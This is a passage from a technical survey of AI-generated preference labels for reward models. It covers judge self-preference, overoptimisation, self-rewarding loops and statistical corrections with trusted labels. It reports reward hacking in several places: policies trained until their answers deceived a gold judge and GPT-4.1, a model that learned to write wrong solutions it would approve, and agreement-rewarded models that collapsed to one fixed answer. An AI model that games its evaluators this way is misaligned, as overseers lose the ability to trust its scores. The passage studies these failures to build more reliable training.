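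By this measure, larger judges were fairer. On general instructions, with Llama 3.1 70B as the opponent, self-preference was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 2.1 points for Qwen2.5 14B. Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the published data and got the opposite order. The smallest judge gave its own losing answers 49.8% of the vote, as random choice would, and this was within a quarter of a point of what it gave other models' losing answers. The 14B judge gave its own losing answers only 24.9%, but this was 9.2 points more than it gave other models' losing answers. The larger model is still the better judge because it makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of its mistakes depends on authorship.

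Style seems to account for some of the remaining preference. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same lively style, and the measured self-preference of an untuned Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. However, a model as strong as DeepSeek-V3 may also have evened out the quality of the answers, which would lower the score of any judge that mostly guesses.

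In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove differences in quality from the comparison. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 prompts, and the researchers kept pairs of answers whose scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They counted how often a judge chose its own answer when the pair was presented in either order, then subtracted a baseline from pairs written by other models.

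LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of these pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its self-preference was +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, at −0.229, as it usually preferred other models' answers. Eight of the 20 judges significantly favoured themselves and nine significantly favoured others. Current models evidently do not all favour their own answers, so a developer has to measure self-preference for the particular judge.

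It is less clear what these numbers measure. The baseline can't fully remove general preferences for style, although Yang, Hu and colleagues say that it removes them. Every other model takes its turn as the target, so the baseline is roughly half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. A judge that likes long answers and writes long answers would still appear to favour itself. Llama 3.2 3B scored close to zero because its verdict changed with the order in almost 99% of the baseline pairs, so its score isn't good evidence about self-preference either. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrate the way Claude writes, Claude may be right to prefer other models' answers that they score as equal to its own.

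Pombal and colleagues avoided some of these problems by scoring answers to medical questions against written criteria, with the majority vote of five judges as the reference. After a correction for its general leniency, GPT-5 still scored its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than the reference did. That difference could decide a comparison between two good answers, and most comparisons are of this kind when a developer collects pairs from several strong models.

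### Related models and shared mistakes

A judge may also favour models that resemble it. Pombal and colleagues cite 2025 work by Li and others on "preference leakage", in which judges favour models trained on text that the judges generated. This could easily happen if a developer used one strong model to write example answers for training a policy, then used the same model to judge the policy's later answers. The judge would be scoring text from a model that had learned to imitate it, rather than its own text.

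The evidence for favouritism within a model family is weaker. On the medical questions, Pombal and colleagues report that Gemma judges overrate other Gemma models, especially the smallest. Their two larger Gemma judges overrated the smallest by 3.1 and 4.4 points, but four Llama and Qwen judges also overrated it, by between 3.2 and 4.9 points, so its answers probably have faults that many models miss. Roytburg and colleagues also found that their results barely changed when they removed models in the judge's family from the controls.

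Shared mistakes are harder to avoid than favouritism because they affect answers from any model. In experiments by Roytburg and colleagues, judges gave other models' losing answers about 34% of the vote on average. Some of that is guesswork, but the finding that nine frontier judges were worth only about two independent votes suggests that models often make the same mistakes. If the judge and the answering models all wrongly treat equal percentages as cancelling out, the judge will prefer "80" whichever model wrote it, and the reward model will learn the same false rule.

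### What a reward model learns about authorship

The effect of self-preference on a reward model depends on who wrote the answers in each pair. Suppose a judge follows Bradley–Terry probabilities, and its log odds of preferring A to B are

quality gap + b × (own(A) − own(B)) + c × (familiarity(A) − familiarity(B)),

where own is 1 for an answer from the judge's model and 0 for any other. If one model wrote both answers, as in constitutional AI, the authorship term is zero. However large b is, it can't change the label.

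Taking both answers from one model removes only the smaller part of the problem. The familiarity term remains, because even a model's own answers differ in how typical they are. Like a bonus for polish, it can outweigh a small lead in quality. Mistaken beliefs also remain. Together with guesswork, they accounted for most of the votes for wrong answers in the controlled experiments.

When different models wrote the answers, the authorship term can change labels. Roytburg and colleagues measured an average vote of 39% for a judge's own losing answers and 34% for other models', which corresponds to a b of about 0.2. For Llama 3.3 70B on factual questions, b is about 1. A b of 0.2 changes the judge's usual verdict only when the two answers are nearly equal, but a b of 1 changes it even when the other answer is clearly better.

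A reward model doesn't see the author's name, so it can learn this bonus only from traces in the text. Such traces exist, since GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 learned to recognise their own summaries from 500 articles. Those models compared two summaries side by side, whereas a reward model scores each answer alone. When Panickssery and colleagues showed the judges one summary at a time, only GPT-4 could tell its own from the rest with any real accuracy. But a reward model learns from many thousands of pairs, and it can pick up the bonus without identifying the author, by rewarding the phrases and formats that the judge's model uses more than others do.

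No experiment seems to have tested this directly, and Pombal and colleagues leave reward modelling to future work. The closest evidence is about style. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models rely on features such as jargon much more than people do. A direct test would take pairs written by two models, have each model label all of them, and train one reward model on each set of labels. If authorship matters, each reward model should score the writing of the model that labelled its data higher, including on new pairs where the two answers are equally good.

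Correct labels can also train a reward model to favour a strong model's writing style, because that model's answers win most of their pairs. The pairs it loses correct for this by training the reward model not to rely on style alone. If the strong model is also the judge and picks its own answer in most of those pairs, it removes that correction.

Two of the main tests of judges, PPE and JudgeBench, would miss this problem. Both take the correct and incorrect answers in each pair from the same model, so any authorship bonus cancels out. A judge could score well on both tests and still mislabel many pairs in a collection that mixes its own answers with other models'. To detect this, a developer needs checkable pairs in which the judge's model wrote exactly one of the answers, and should report accuracy separately for pairs where that model's answer is correct and pairs where it is incorrect.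 For the judge with a bias of 0.10, those figures would be 90% and 60%.

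## What happens to the limit when a policy is optimised

A test set measures how well a reward model ranks existing answers. A policy in training writes new answers and learns to produce more of whatever scores highest, including answers that the reward model overrates. With enough training, the score can keep rising while true quality falls. This is called overoptimisation, and it can happen even when all of the reward model's training labels are correct.

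### How a search finds rare mistakes

Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly except for one worthless kind, which it scores above everything else. For the coat problem, this might be an answer that repeats "I have checked this" and never gives a price. If the policy writes one such answer in every 1,000, only about 0.2% of random pairs contain one, so the reward model ranks at least 99.8% of random pairs correctly.

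With best-of-N sampling, the worthless kind of answer appears in about 1% of batches of 10, 10% of batches of 100 and 63% of batches of 1,000, and it is selected whenever it appears. Reinforcement learning can also favour it. The policy that maximises average reward minus τ × KL gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(reward/τ), rescaled so the probabilities add up to one. If τ is 1 and the worthless answer's reward is 7 units higher than all the others, its probability rises from 0.1% to about 52%.

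The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) says that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards answers that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the evaluator's scores are least reliable. With AI feedback, a policy can exploit both the judge's mistakes and the reward model's mistakes in copying the judge.

A reward model can be much less accurate on a policy's answers than on other models' answers, even before the policy's training starts. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained five reward models on pairs scored by the same labeller, varying how many of the pairs the policy had written. The reward model trained only on other models' answers was 76.2% accurate on such answers but 58.7% accurate on the policy's. The one trained only on the policy's answers was 63.0% accurate on other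 models' answers and 66.0% accurate on the policy's. A developer who chose between the two on a standard test would pick the one that was worse at judging the policy's answers.

### Overoptimisation with correct labels

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) designed the experiment that most later work follows in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Buying enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a fixed 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. It scored both answers in 100,000 pairs, and the higher-scoring answer was always labelled as preferred, so every label was correct within the simulation.

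The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimised policies against them. They measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score followed two simple curves:

- best-of-N sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

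α reflects how quickly true quality improves at first, and β how quickly the improvement wears off. Setting the slope to zero gives the best stopping point, d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With best-of-N, true quality falls back to its starting level at twice the best d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it with up to 60,000.

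Larger reward models and more labels gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A KL penalty made the policy stop moving earlier but didn't improve the gold score at a given KL distance, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also worked out what random errors alone would do. Suppose a reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both following normal distributions centred on zero. Then, for answers with a given score,

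expected gold score = score × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, each extra unit of score brings half a unit of true quality, so quality rises more slowly than the score but does not fall. The gold score did fall in the experiments, so there must have been another cause. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike those in the training data. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the training pairs, a reward model that learns this will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

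Correct labels can therefore appear worse than AI labels if a policy is optimised too far. Take two invented reward models used for best-of-N sampling, one trained on correct labels, with an α of 1 and a β of 0.25, and the other on a judge's labels, with an α of 0.9 and a β of 0.3. The first policy's gold score peaks at 1.0 when the distance d is 2, and the second's peaks at 0.675 when d is 1.5. The correct labels do better at any given distance. But if a researcher pushes the first policy to a d of 3.2, its gold score drops to 0.64, which is below the second policy's peak, and the AI labels appear better. A fair comparison needs the whole curve for each policy, and finding the peak requires a true score, which developers lack on open-ended tasks.

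The experiment also leaves out the main danger with AI feedback, which is the judge's systematic errors. These errors make labels differ from what people actually want, and Gao and colleagues note that their set-up doesn't capture such differences.

Training directly on preference pairs, as DPO does, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

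### Does a consistent judge prevent it?

One well-known result seems to favour AI judges. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simulator of human feedback and compared three sources of labels for the answers of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model: crowdworkers, a pool of 13 simulated annotators, and GPT-4 with a single prompt. The simulated annotators were made from several language models and prompts, with 25% of the labels flipped at random. Policies trained on labels from the crowdworkers or the simulated pool improved and then got worse as optimisation continued, while policies trained on the single-prompt GPT-4 labels did not get worse.

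Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which is then easier to overoptimise. Their figures support this. When they compared one annotation with the majority of three others, the average error was 0.35 for people, 0.43 for the simulated pool and 0.10 for GPT-4. Flipping labels alone produced some overoptimisation. The formula for random errors also makes this plausible, since at a 25% error rate four labels are only as informative as one clean label. The 10,000 pairs in the experiment would then be about as informative as 2,500 clean ones, which is close to the number below which Gao and colleagues' reward models learned almost nothing.

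However, the same GPT-4 prompt labelled the training pairs and graded the finished policies, so the absence of a decline shows only that the policies still scored well with GPT-4.

In a smaller test, people compared each policy's answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The starting model won 44% of the time, the policy trained on the simulated pool's labels 43%, the one trained on GPT-4's labels 50%, and the one trained on human labels 55%. So consistent labels did help, which GPT-4's own grades could not have shown. But people graded the GPT-4-trained policy at only one point in its training, so the test doesn't show whether its win rate would have declined later. Crowdworkers and simulated annotators also both preferred longer answers, so neither kind of grader would have exposed that bias.

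### When the policy deceives the gold judge

A 2026 experiment by Liu and colleagues, with gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, shows how misleading such a judge can be. They used about 164,000 of its scores, from 0 to 9, to train smaller judges built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, and were trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning (distillation) and then trained further with reinforcement learning.

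Each judge then supplied the reward for training policies. The policies started from three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and trained for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge graded the trained policies on 1,000 new prompts. Nearly every policy ended up with close to the maximum score from the judge that had trained it.

The gold judge's grades were very different. For policies trained on judges that didn't reason, they rose at first and then fell sharply. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty. For policies trained on the distilled reasoning judges, the grades rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly to very high levels.

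Each judge's agreement with the gold judge would not have predicted this. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and gives partial credit for close scores, with 100 as perfect agreement.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' grades from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
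| 8B, reasoning trained by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, distilled reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to very high levels |
| 8B, distilled reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to very high levels |

Policies trained with the highest-agreement judge overoptimised, while those trained with a much smaller judge with lower agreement didn't seem to. In a further test, 8-billion-parameter judges compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them. After training, they matched the gold judge's choice on 90.0% of pairs without reasoning and 94.8% with it. Despite this seemingly modest gap, the policies showed the same split in overoptimisation.

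When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the policies had earned their high grades with answers that deceived the gold judge. A researcher who saw only those grades would wrongly conclude that distilled reasoning solves overoptimisation. Rewording the gold judge's instructions to guard against the deception didn't help. The answers also fooled GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the policy above Gemini 2.5.

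So overoptimisation occurred in both groups, but the gold judge detected it in only one. A judge trained on the gold judge's reasoning probably makes the same errors, in which case a policy that exploits one judge will also exploit the other. This fits the finding that reasoning judges trained without distillation led to an ordinary decline in the gold judge's scores.

The same doubt applies to the GPT-4 result in *AlpacaFarm*, although nobody found deception there. A limit measured by a gold judge's grades means little if policies can approach it with answers that are useless to readers. When answers are graded against real ground truth, such as the price of the coat, persuasive wording can't raise the grade.

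### Accuracy and the speed of learning

Even without deception, the more accurate of two reward models isn't always the better one for training a policy. Razin and colleagues explain one reason. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also needs the scores to differ enough to show the policy which way to change. They measure this by reward variance, which for two answers A and B drawn at random from the policy is

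reward variance = ½ × average of (r(A) − r(B))².

Suppose a policy gives the right price for the coat half the time and the same wrong price otherwise. One reward model scores the right price 0.51 and the wrong one 0.50, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both are perfectly accurate, but the variances of their scores are 0.000025 and 0.16. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a fixed amount is at least proportional to variance^(−1/3). All else equal, this minimum time is about 19 times as long for the first reward model.

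Razin and colleagues then trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters using seven different rewards. They put the rewards on a common scale, because multiplying every score by 10 would otherwise multiply the variance by 100. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The correlation with accuracy was negative partly because the researchers had included a perfectly accurate reward and deliberately reduced its variance. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

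For the first couple of passes, some of the less accurate reward models improved the policy faster than the true reward did. With longer training, their gains levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. (The "true" reward was ArmoRM, another reward model, so this is one more simulation with a gold judge.) In a short run, AI labels could therefore produce a better policy than correct labels would. This wouldn't contradict the ceiling claim, which is about accuracy. The exception doesn't apply to best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores.

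Variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's answers and nearly identical scores to another's. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. The reward model with the highest variance was inaccurate, and it produced the largest gains in its own score but not the largest gains in true reward.

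In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They saved reward models at many stages of training and used them to train small, old T5 models to answer factual questions. The best policy for each of relevance, factuality and completeness came from a moderately accurate reward model.

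This evidence is weak. The reward models used to grade the policies were only 70–78% accurate, about the same as the best ones used in training, so they could easily have misjudged which policy was better. Many reward models were moderately accurate and few were at the top of the range, so if luck played much part in the results, the best policy would probably come from the larger group. The experiment is a reason not to choose a reward model by accuracy alone, but it doesn't show that mistakes are useful.

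### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A judge can also be accurate on a test by relying on a shortcut that a policy will later exploit. Wang, Liu and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team tried to measure this in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) by comparing a judge's reasons with those of human experts. They split each expert's explanation into separate points, asked the judge to list its reasons, and had another language model match the two lists one to one. Their measure, rationale consistency, is the average share of the expert's points that are matched in the judge's list.

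In one example, a user wants advertisements of no more than 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both pick the answer that the expert preferred. The larger model, o3, identifies that the other answer exceeds the limit and never names the product. The smaller model gives credit for emojis and for a heading that claims the advertisements are under 100 characters. It recovers none of the expert's four points, while o3 recovers three.

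These two verdicts count the same on a test of preferred answers, but using them as rewards would train different behaviour. A policy trained on the larger model's reasoning would have to keep its advertisements short, whereas one trained on the smaller model's reasoning would only have to add the heading.

Across 19 models, accuracy and rationale consistency generally rose together, with large exceptions. o3-mini's accuracy was close to o3's, but its rationale consistency was nearly 50% lower. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the experts' points. Some of the missing 60% may be harmless, because a judge can have good reasons that an expert didn't write down. A judge's stated reasons also may not be what determined its verdict.

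The researchers then trained a judge whose reward was a score for its reasons if its verdict was right and zero if it was wrong. The judge reached 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, 3 and 7 points more than judges rewarded only for the verdict. Rationale consistency rose from 25% to 37%. The JudgeBench result is useful evidence about the transfer claim, because the training data were human preferences and JudgeBench has checkable answers. A policy trained with the new judge also did 7% better on creative writing in Arena-Hard, but this is weaker evidence, because a language model grades Arena-Hard and Liu and colleagues' policies had fooled a language model grader on that benchmark.

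### Policies that judge themselves

The distance between judge and policy disappears when one model does both jobs. Yuan, Pang and colleagues hoped in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) that such a model could avoid the limit set by a fixed reward model, because its judging would improve along with its writing. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of judging that agreed with human rankings.

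In each round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each answer three times on a 5-point scale. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair, and DPO training on these pairs produced the next model. The first round of self-scored data had 3,964 pairs and the second had 6,942. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the grader, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. Its agreement with human rankings also improved.

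Performance in mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the method mostly helps a model use what it already knows, and they expected the gains to run out eventually. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, attributes the stall to the feedback, which stops improving because the loop trains the model's writing but not its judging. A later method, Meta-Rewarding, also has the model grade its own judgments and trains it on those grades. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) treats it as an open question whether training a verifier on itself removes the circularity or just moves it elsewhere.

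The limit is easier to see in training loops that reward agreement instead of a judge's score, because researchers can run them on maths problems and count the correct answers. In majority voting, the model answers a question many times, and answers that match the most common one earn the reward. Suppose that on 60 of 100 questions the model is right 70% of the time, while on the other 40 it gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time and the right one 30%. Its accuracy starts at 54%. Training on the majority vote can raise it to 60%, but only by making the model wrong every time on the other 40. Ground-truth rewards could in principle raise it to 100%, because the model gives the right answer often enough on every question to learn from it.

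With further training, accuracy can fall below that limit. The reward only requires the model's answers to match each other, so a policy could earn the maximum reward by giving one fixed answer to every problem. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), accuracy on new problems collapsed just as the reward for matching answers jumped. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared training on majority votes with training on ground-truth labels. The two did equally well at first, so a short experiment would have suggested that the correct labels were unnecessary, but majority voting eventually led to a collapse under every training setting the researchers tried.

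*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) presents a more optimistic theory, with guarantees for a loop in which an answer's reward is the log of the probability the model already gives it. This makes probable answers more probable, so it helps only if the model's likelier answers also tend to be better. On the coat problem, a model that gives "80" the highest probability would become certain of it.

The optimisation method alone can also make a policy collapse, even when the rewards are correct. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems with a reward based on whether its code was correct. The share of problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. A researcher therefore needs a matching run with correct rewards to attribute a decline to AI labels, as in the comparison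 with majority voting.

A small amount of ground truth may be enough to keep a loop stable. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model based on its own answers to questions about its solutions. After a long run, the model had learned to write wrong solutions that it would then approve. This collapse didn't occur when the evaluator had the correct answer for 1% of the prompts. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) also bases part of its reward on a rule-based check that a judge's biases can't influence. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, keeps a ground-truth term in the objective because a model can be perfectly consistent by giving trivial answers.

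## What corrections can recover

Collecting more judgments from the same judge reduces random errors but not systematic ones. Removing systematic errors requires another source of information, such as a second judge with different faults, a reference answer or a sample of trusted labels. Trusted labels are the most reliable of these and the most expensive, so a developer will want to know how few are enough.

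### Both orders and repeated votes

Shuffling the answers turns order bias into random error. Judging every pair in both orders can remove the bias, depending on how the developer combines the two verdicts. The earlier judge adds 2 units to whichever answer comes first. If the better answer leads by 0.5 in quality, its log odds are 2.5 when it comes first and −1.5 when it comes second. Averaging the two corresponding probabilities gives the better answer a 55% chance. Averaging the log odds gives 0.5, or a probability of 62%, which is what an unbiased judge would give, because the bonus cancels out.

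When a judge returns only a verdict, there are no log odds to average, but the developer can keep only the pairs on which the verdicts from both answer orders agree. In the example, 23% of pairs like this one are kept, and 73% of their labels are correct. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, Qwen-Plus and GLM-4-Plus, and each changed its verdict on more than 45% of pairs when the order changed. They counted those pairs as ties. A tie is a useful label for a reward model if the answers are close in quality, but a strong order bias also produces ties between answers of quite different quality.

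Repeated votes also reduce random error, but they are often a poor use of money unless pairs are scarcer than judgments. If a judge errs at random on 20% of pairs, the majority of three independent votes errs on 10.4%. By the earlier formula, a label with error rate e is worth (1 − 2e)² of a clean one, so three votes on one pair are worth 0.63 of a clean label, while single votes on three different pairs are worth 1.08 clean labels in total.

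Deleting contradictory verdicts has a similarly modest effect. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried their cycle-breaking method with four judging prompts, and it beat plain win rates by 0.6 to 1.5 points on Arena-Hard.

### Panels of different judges

Suppose three judges are each right on 80% of pairs, and their majority verdict becomes the label. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

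0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

If three judges are each right on 80% of pairs and make identical errors, their majority vote is also right on 80%. The majority does worse than a single judge if exactly two judges are wrong whenever any judge is wrong. The three judges make 60 mistakes in 100 pairs, so the majority is wrong on 30 and right on 70. Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would reach 98%, but Gupta and Joshi's figure of about two independent votes for nine frontier judges suggests that real panels fall well short of that.

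For a reward model, the panel's verdicts on misleading pairs matter more than its overall accuracy. Suppose a judge that favours polish is right on 40% of the pairs in which the polished answer is wrong, and a judge without that bias is right on 80% of them. The table assumes that the judges' errors on these pairs are otherwise independent.

| Panel | Majority accuracy on misleading pairs |
|---|---|
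| One judge that favours polish | 40% |
| Three judges that favour polish | 35% |
| Two that favour polish and one that doesn't | 54% |
| One that favours polish and two that don't | 77% |

Voting makes a shared bias worse, because the majority repeats the usual mistake more consistently than any one judge. A single judge without the bias is enough here to make the majority right more than half the time, and with enough data the reward model then learns the right order. Choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee that one of them lacks the bias. In Soumik's test, judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta all favoured markdown.

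A panel can also get an average nearly right while mislabelling many pairs. The three-model panel that Chen, Wang and colleagues used as a gold judge gave one model a win rate of 66%, close to the 63% from human judges, yet the panel and the humans disagreed on 26 of the 100 pairs. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel in a win rate, but each remains in the training data as a wrong label. In arguing for pooling judges, the researchers also assume that each judge's bias is small or varies around zero, which would not hold if the judges all favoured polished answers.

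Averaging can also be done after training. Liu, Shi and Sun describe two defences for the policy stage. One replaces a single reward model with the average of several. The other subtracts a penalty for uncertainty in the reward estimate, so the policy maximises r − λs, where s measures the uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both protect against quirks of a particular reward model. But if all the reward models learned from the same judge, they will share its systematic errors, which disagreement between the models will not reveal.

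### Prompts and training against bias

*No Free Labels* found that having the judge reason before its verdict, or giving it a reference answer, helps most when the judge didn't already know the answer. Neither method addresses a judge's preference for polished writing when it compares, for example, letters of condolence.

A different kind of prompt asks the judge to compare answers on separate dimensions of quality instead of giving one overall verdict. Yang, Hu and colleagues found that this reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average without any retraining, which they attribute to simpler comparisons leaving less room for intuition. A fairer judge isn't always more accurate, though, so a developer should measure accuracy before and after changing the prompt, separately for pairs the judge's own model wins and pairs it loses.

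Making judgments more consistent can also make them less accurate, as with the judging prompts that Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared, but the loss of accuracy barely affected their policies. Policies trained on plain win rates scored 51.4 with the least accurate prompt and 51.0 with the most accurate one. That difference is too small to favour either prompt, so a gain in measured accuracy may not improve the policy.

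Training can reduce a particular bias more directly, as Bharadwaj and colleagues' extra pairs did for jargon and vagueness. It can also overshoot, as in the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues found penalising padded answers. Someone must also notice a bias before it can be corrected this way. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) consider it infeasible to list and correct every bias by hand.

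### Correcting with a trusted sample

A sample of trusted labels can correct errors that nobody has identified, because it records how often the judge is wrong without requiring an explanation. The simplest use is to correct an average. Suppose an audit shows that a judge passes 95% of correct maths answers and 20% of wrong ones. If it passes 65% of a policy's answers, the policy's accuracy is

(0.65 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 60%.

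*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same two rates in its estimate, and one version lets them vary between groups of answers. The rates need to be current. If training makes the policy's wrong answers more persuasive and the judge starts to pass 40% of them, the judge will pass 73% of all answers while the policy's true accuracy is still 60%. Correcting that 73% with the old rates would give an estimated accuracy of 71%.

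Correcting the training itself takes more work. Liu, Shi and Sun point to *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, by Xia and colleagues, as a method for combining plentiful AI labels with a few human ones. Its first estimator, debiased DPO, starts with the usual loss on the AI-labelled pairs and subtracts an estimate of the judge's effect on it:

corrected loss = average loss on AI-labelled pairs − average over trusted pairs of (loss with the judge's label − loss with the human label).

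The judge also has to label the trusted pairs, so that each has both labels. For a Bradley–Terry loss, let d be the reward of the answer the judge chose minus the reward of the other answer. If the human label agrees with the judge's, the difference in brackets is zero. If it disagrees, the difference is −log σ(d) + log σ(−d), which equals −d. Subtracting this adds d to the loss, so training lowers the reward of the answer the judge wrongly chose.

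Suppose the judge picks the wrong coat price 73% of the time over many similar pairs. Training on its labels alone would put the wrong answer ahead by 1. If the trusted labels always favour the right price, the correction cancels the judge's average error on such pairs and puts the right answer ahead, without anyone specifying polish in the training procedure. This works only if the trusted sample contains enough pairs of that kind. A small sample also risks overfitting, because a flexible model can keep reducing the corrected loss by giving a few audited pairs increasingly extreme scores.

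In DPO, the policy's log probabilities, compared with the reference policy's, take the place of the rewards. The method also gives each trusted pair a weight, in case the human-labelled answers came from a different model. A pair that is twice as likely in the AI-labelled data as in the human-labelled data counts double. The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- The true reward is bounded, and some policy in the class that the developer is training can represent it.
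- The reference policy's probabilities and the weights all stay above a fixed ε.
- The class of policies has limited complexity, measured by v.
- The judge's label differs from the human one with a probability of order ν, whatever the pair.

With N AI-labelled pairs and n human-labelled ones, the trained policy's average true reward then falls short of the best policy's by at most the order of

(1 / (βε)) × (√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × error in the weights),

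where β is the strength of the KL penalty. A large supply of AI labels makes the first term small. In the second term, a disagreement rate of 10% has the same effect as ten times as many human labels. This is an upper bound with unknown constants, so it doesn't promise a tenfold saving, but it does explain why a better judge needs fewer human labels to correct it.

The second estimator, debiased IPO, does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. It estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to the reference policy's, then subtracts the judge's estimated bias. Both the judge's preference probabilities and the estimate of how likely each human-labelled answer was can be wrong. The guarantee depends on the product of these two errors, so two errors of 10% contribute only 1%. If both errors shrink fast enough and AI labels greatly outnumber human ones, no regular estimator of that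 preference rate has a smaller variance in large samples.

Xia and colleagues compared each corrected policy with one trained on the uncorrected mixture of labels and one trained entirely on trusted labels. The table gives win rates against reference answers, which a language model judged. The policies generated their answers with little randomness. The last column shows how much of the gap between the other two policies the correction closed.

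| Task and source of errors | Method | Uncorrected | Corrected | All trusted | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random flips | Debiased DPO | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue, random flips | Debiased DPO | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue, a weaker model's labels | Debiased DPO | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |
| Summaries, a weaker model's labels | Debiased IPO | 77.6% | 79.0% | 84.3% | 21% |

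In the first two rows, the researchers flipped 40% of the labels at random and then restored the correct label for a fifth of the pairs. The paper calls these labels biased, but random flips don't depend on any feature of the answers, so the results are weak evidence about a bias toward polished answers. The last two rows are closer to real AI feedback because the labels came from a weaker model, with a stronger model replacing the human labelers. In these rows, the correction closed less of the gap. The stronger model also graded the policies, so these rows measure agreement with its judgments.

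The main comparisons leave out a policy trained on the trusted labels alone, which would show how much the AI labels contributed. One result suggests that much of the improvement came from the trusted labels. When the researchers gave them extra weight in the last experiment, the win rate rose from 79.0% to 82.4%. The experiments also correct a policy's loss, not a reward model's. The same algebra applies to a reward model because the two losses have the same form, but whether it would bring the same gains is untested.

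### Choosing which pairs people label

A developer can also replace the judge's labels on selected pairs with trusted ones. Suppose a judge labels 10,000 pairs and is right on 90% of the 8,000 where the polished answer is correct and 40% of the 2,000 where it is wrong, or 80% overall. The developer can obtain 1,000 trusted labels.

If people relabel 1,000 pairs at random, overall accuracy rises to 82% and accuracy on the misleading pairs rises to 46%. Because that is below half, a flexible reward model with enough data of this kind would still learn to prefer polish. If people relabel 1,000 misleading pairs instead, overall accuracy rises to 86% and accuracy on the misleading pairs to 70%. The reward model can then learn the correct order everywhere, so its own accuracy would approach 100% instead of 80%, even though label accuracy is only four points higher.

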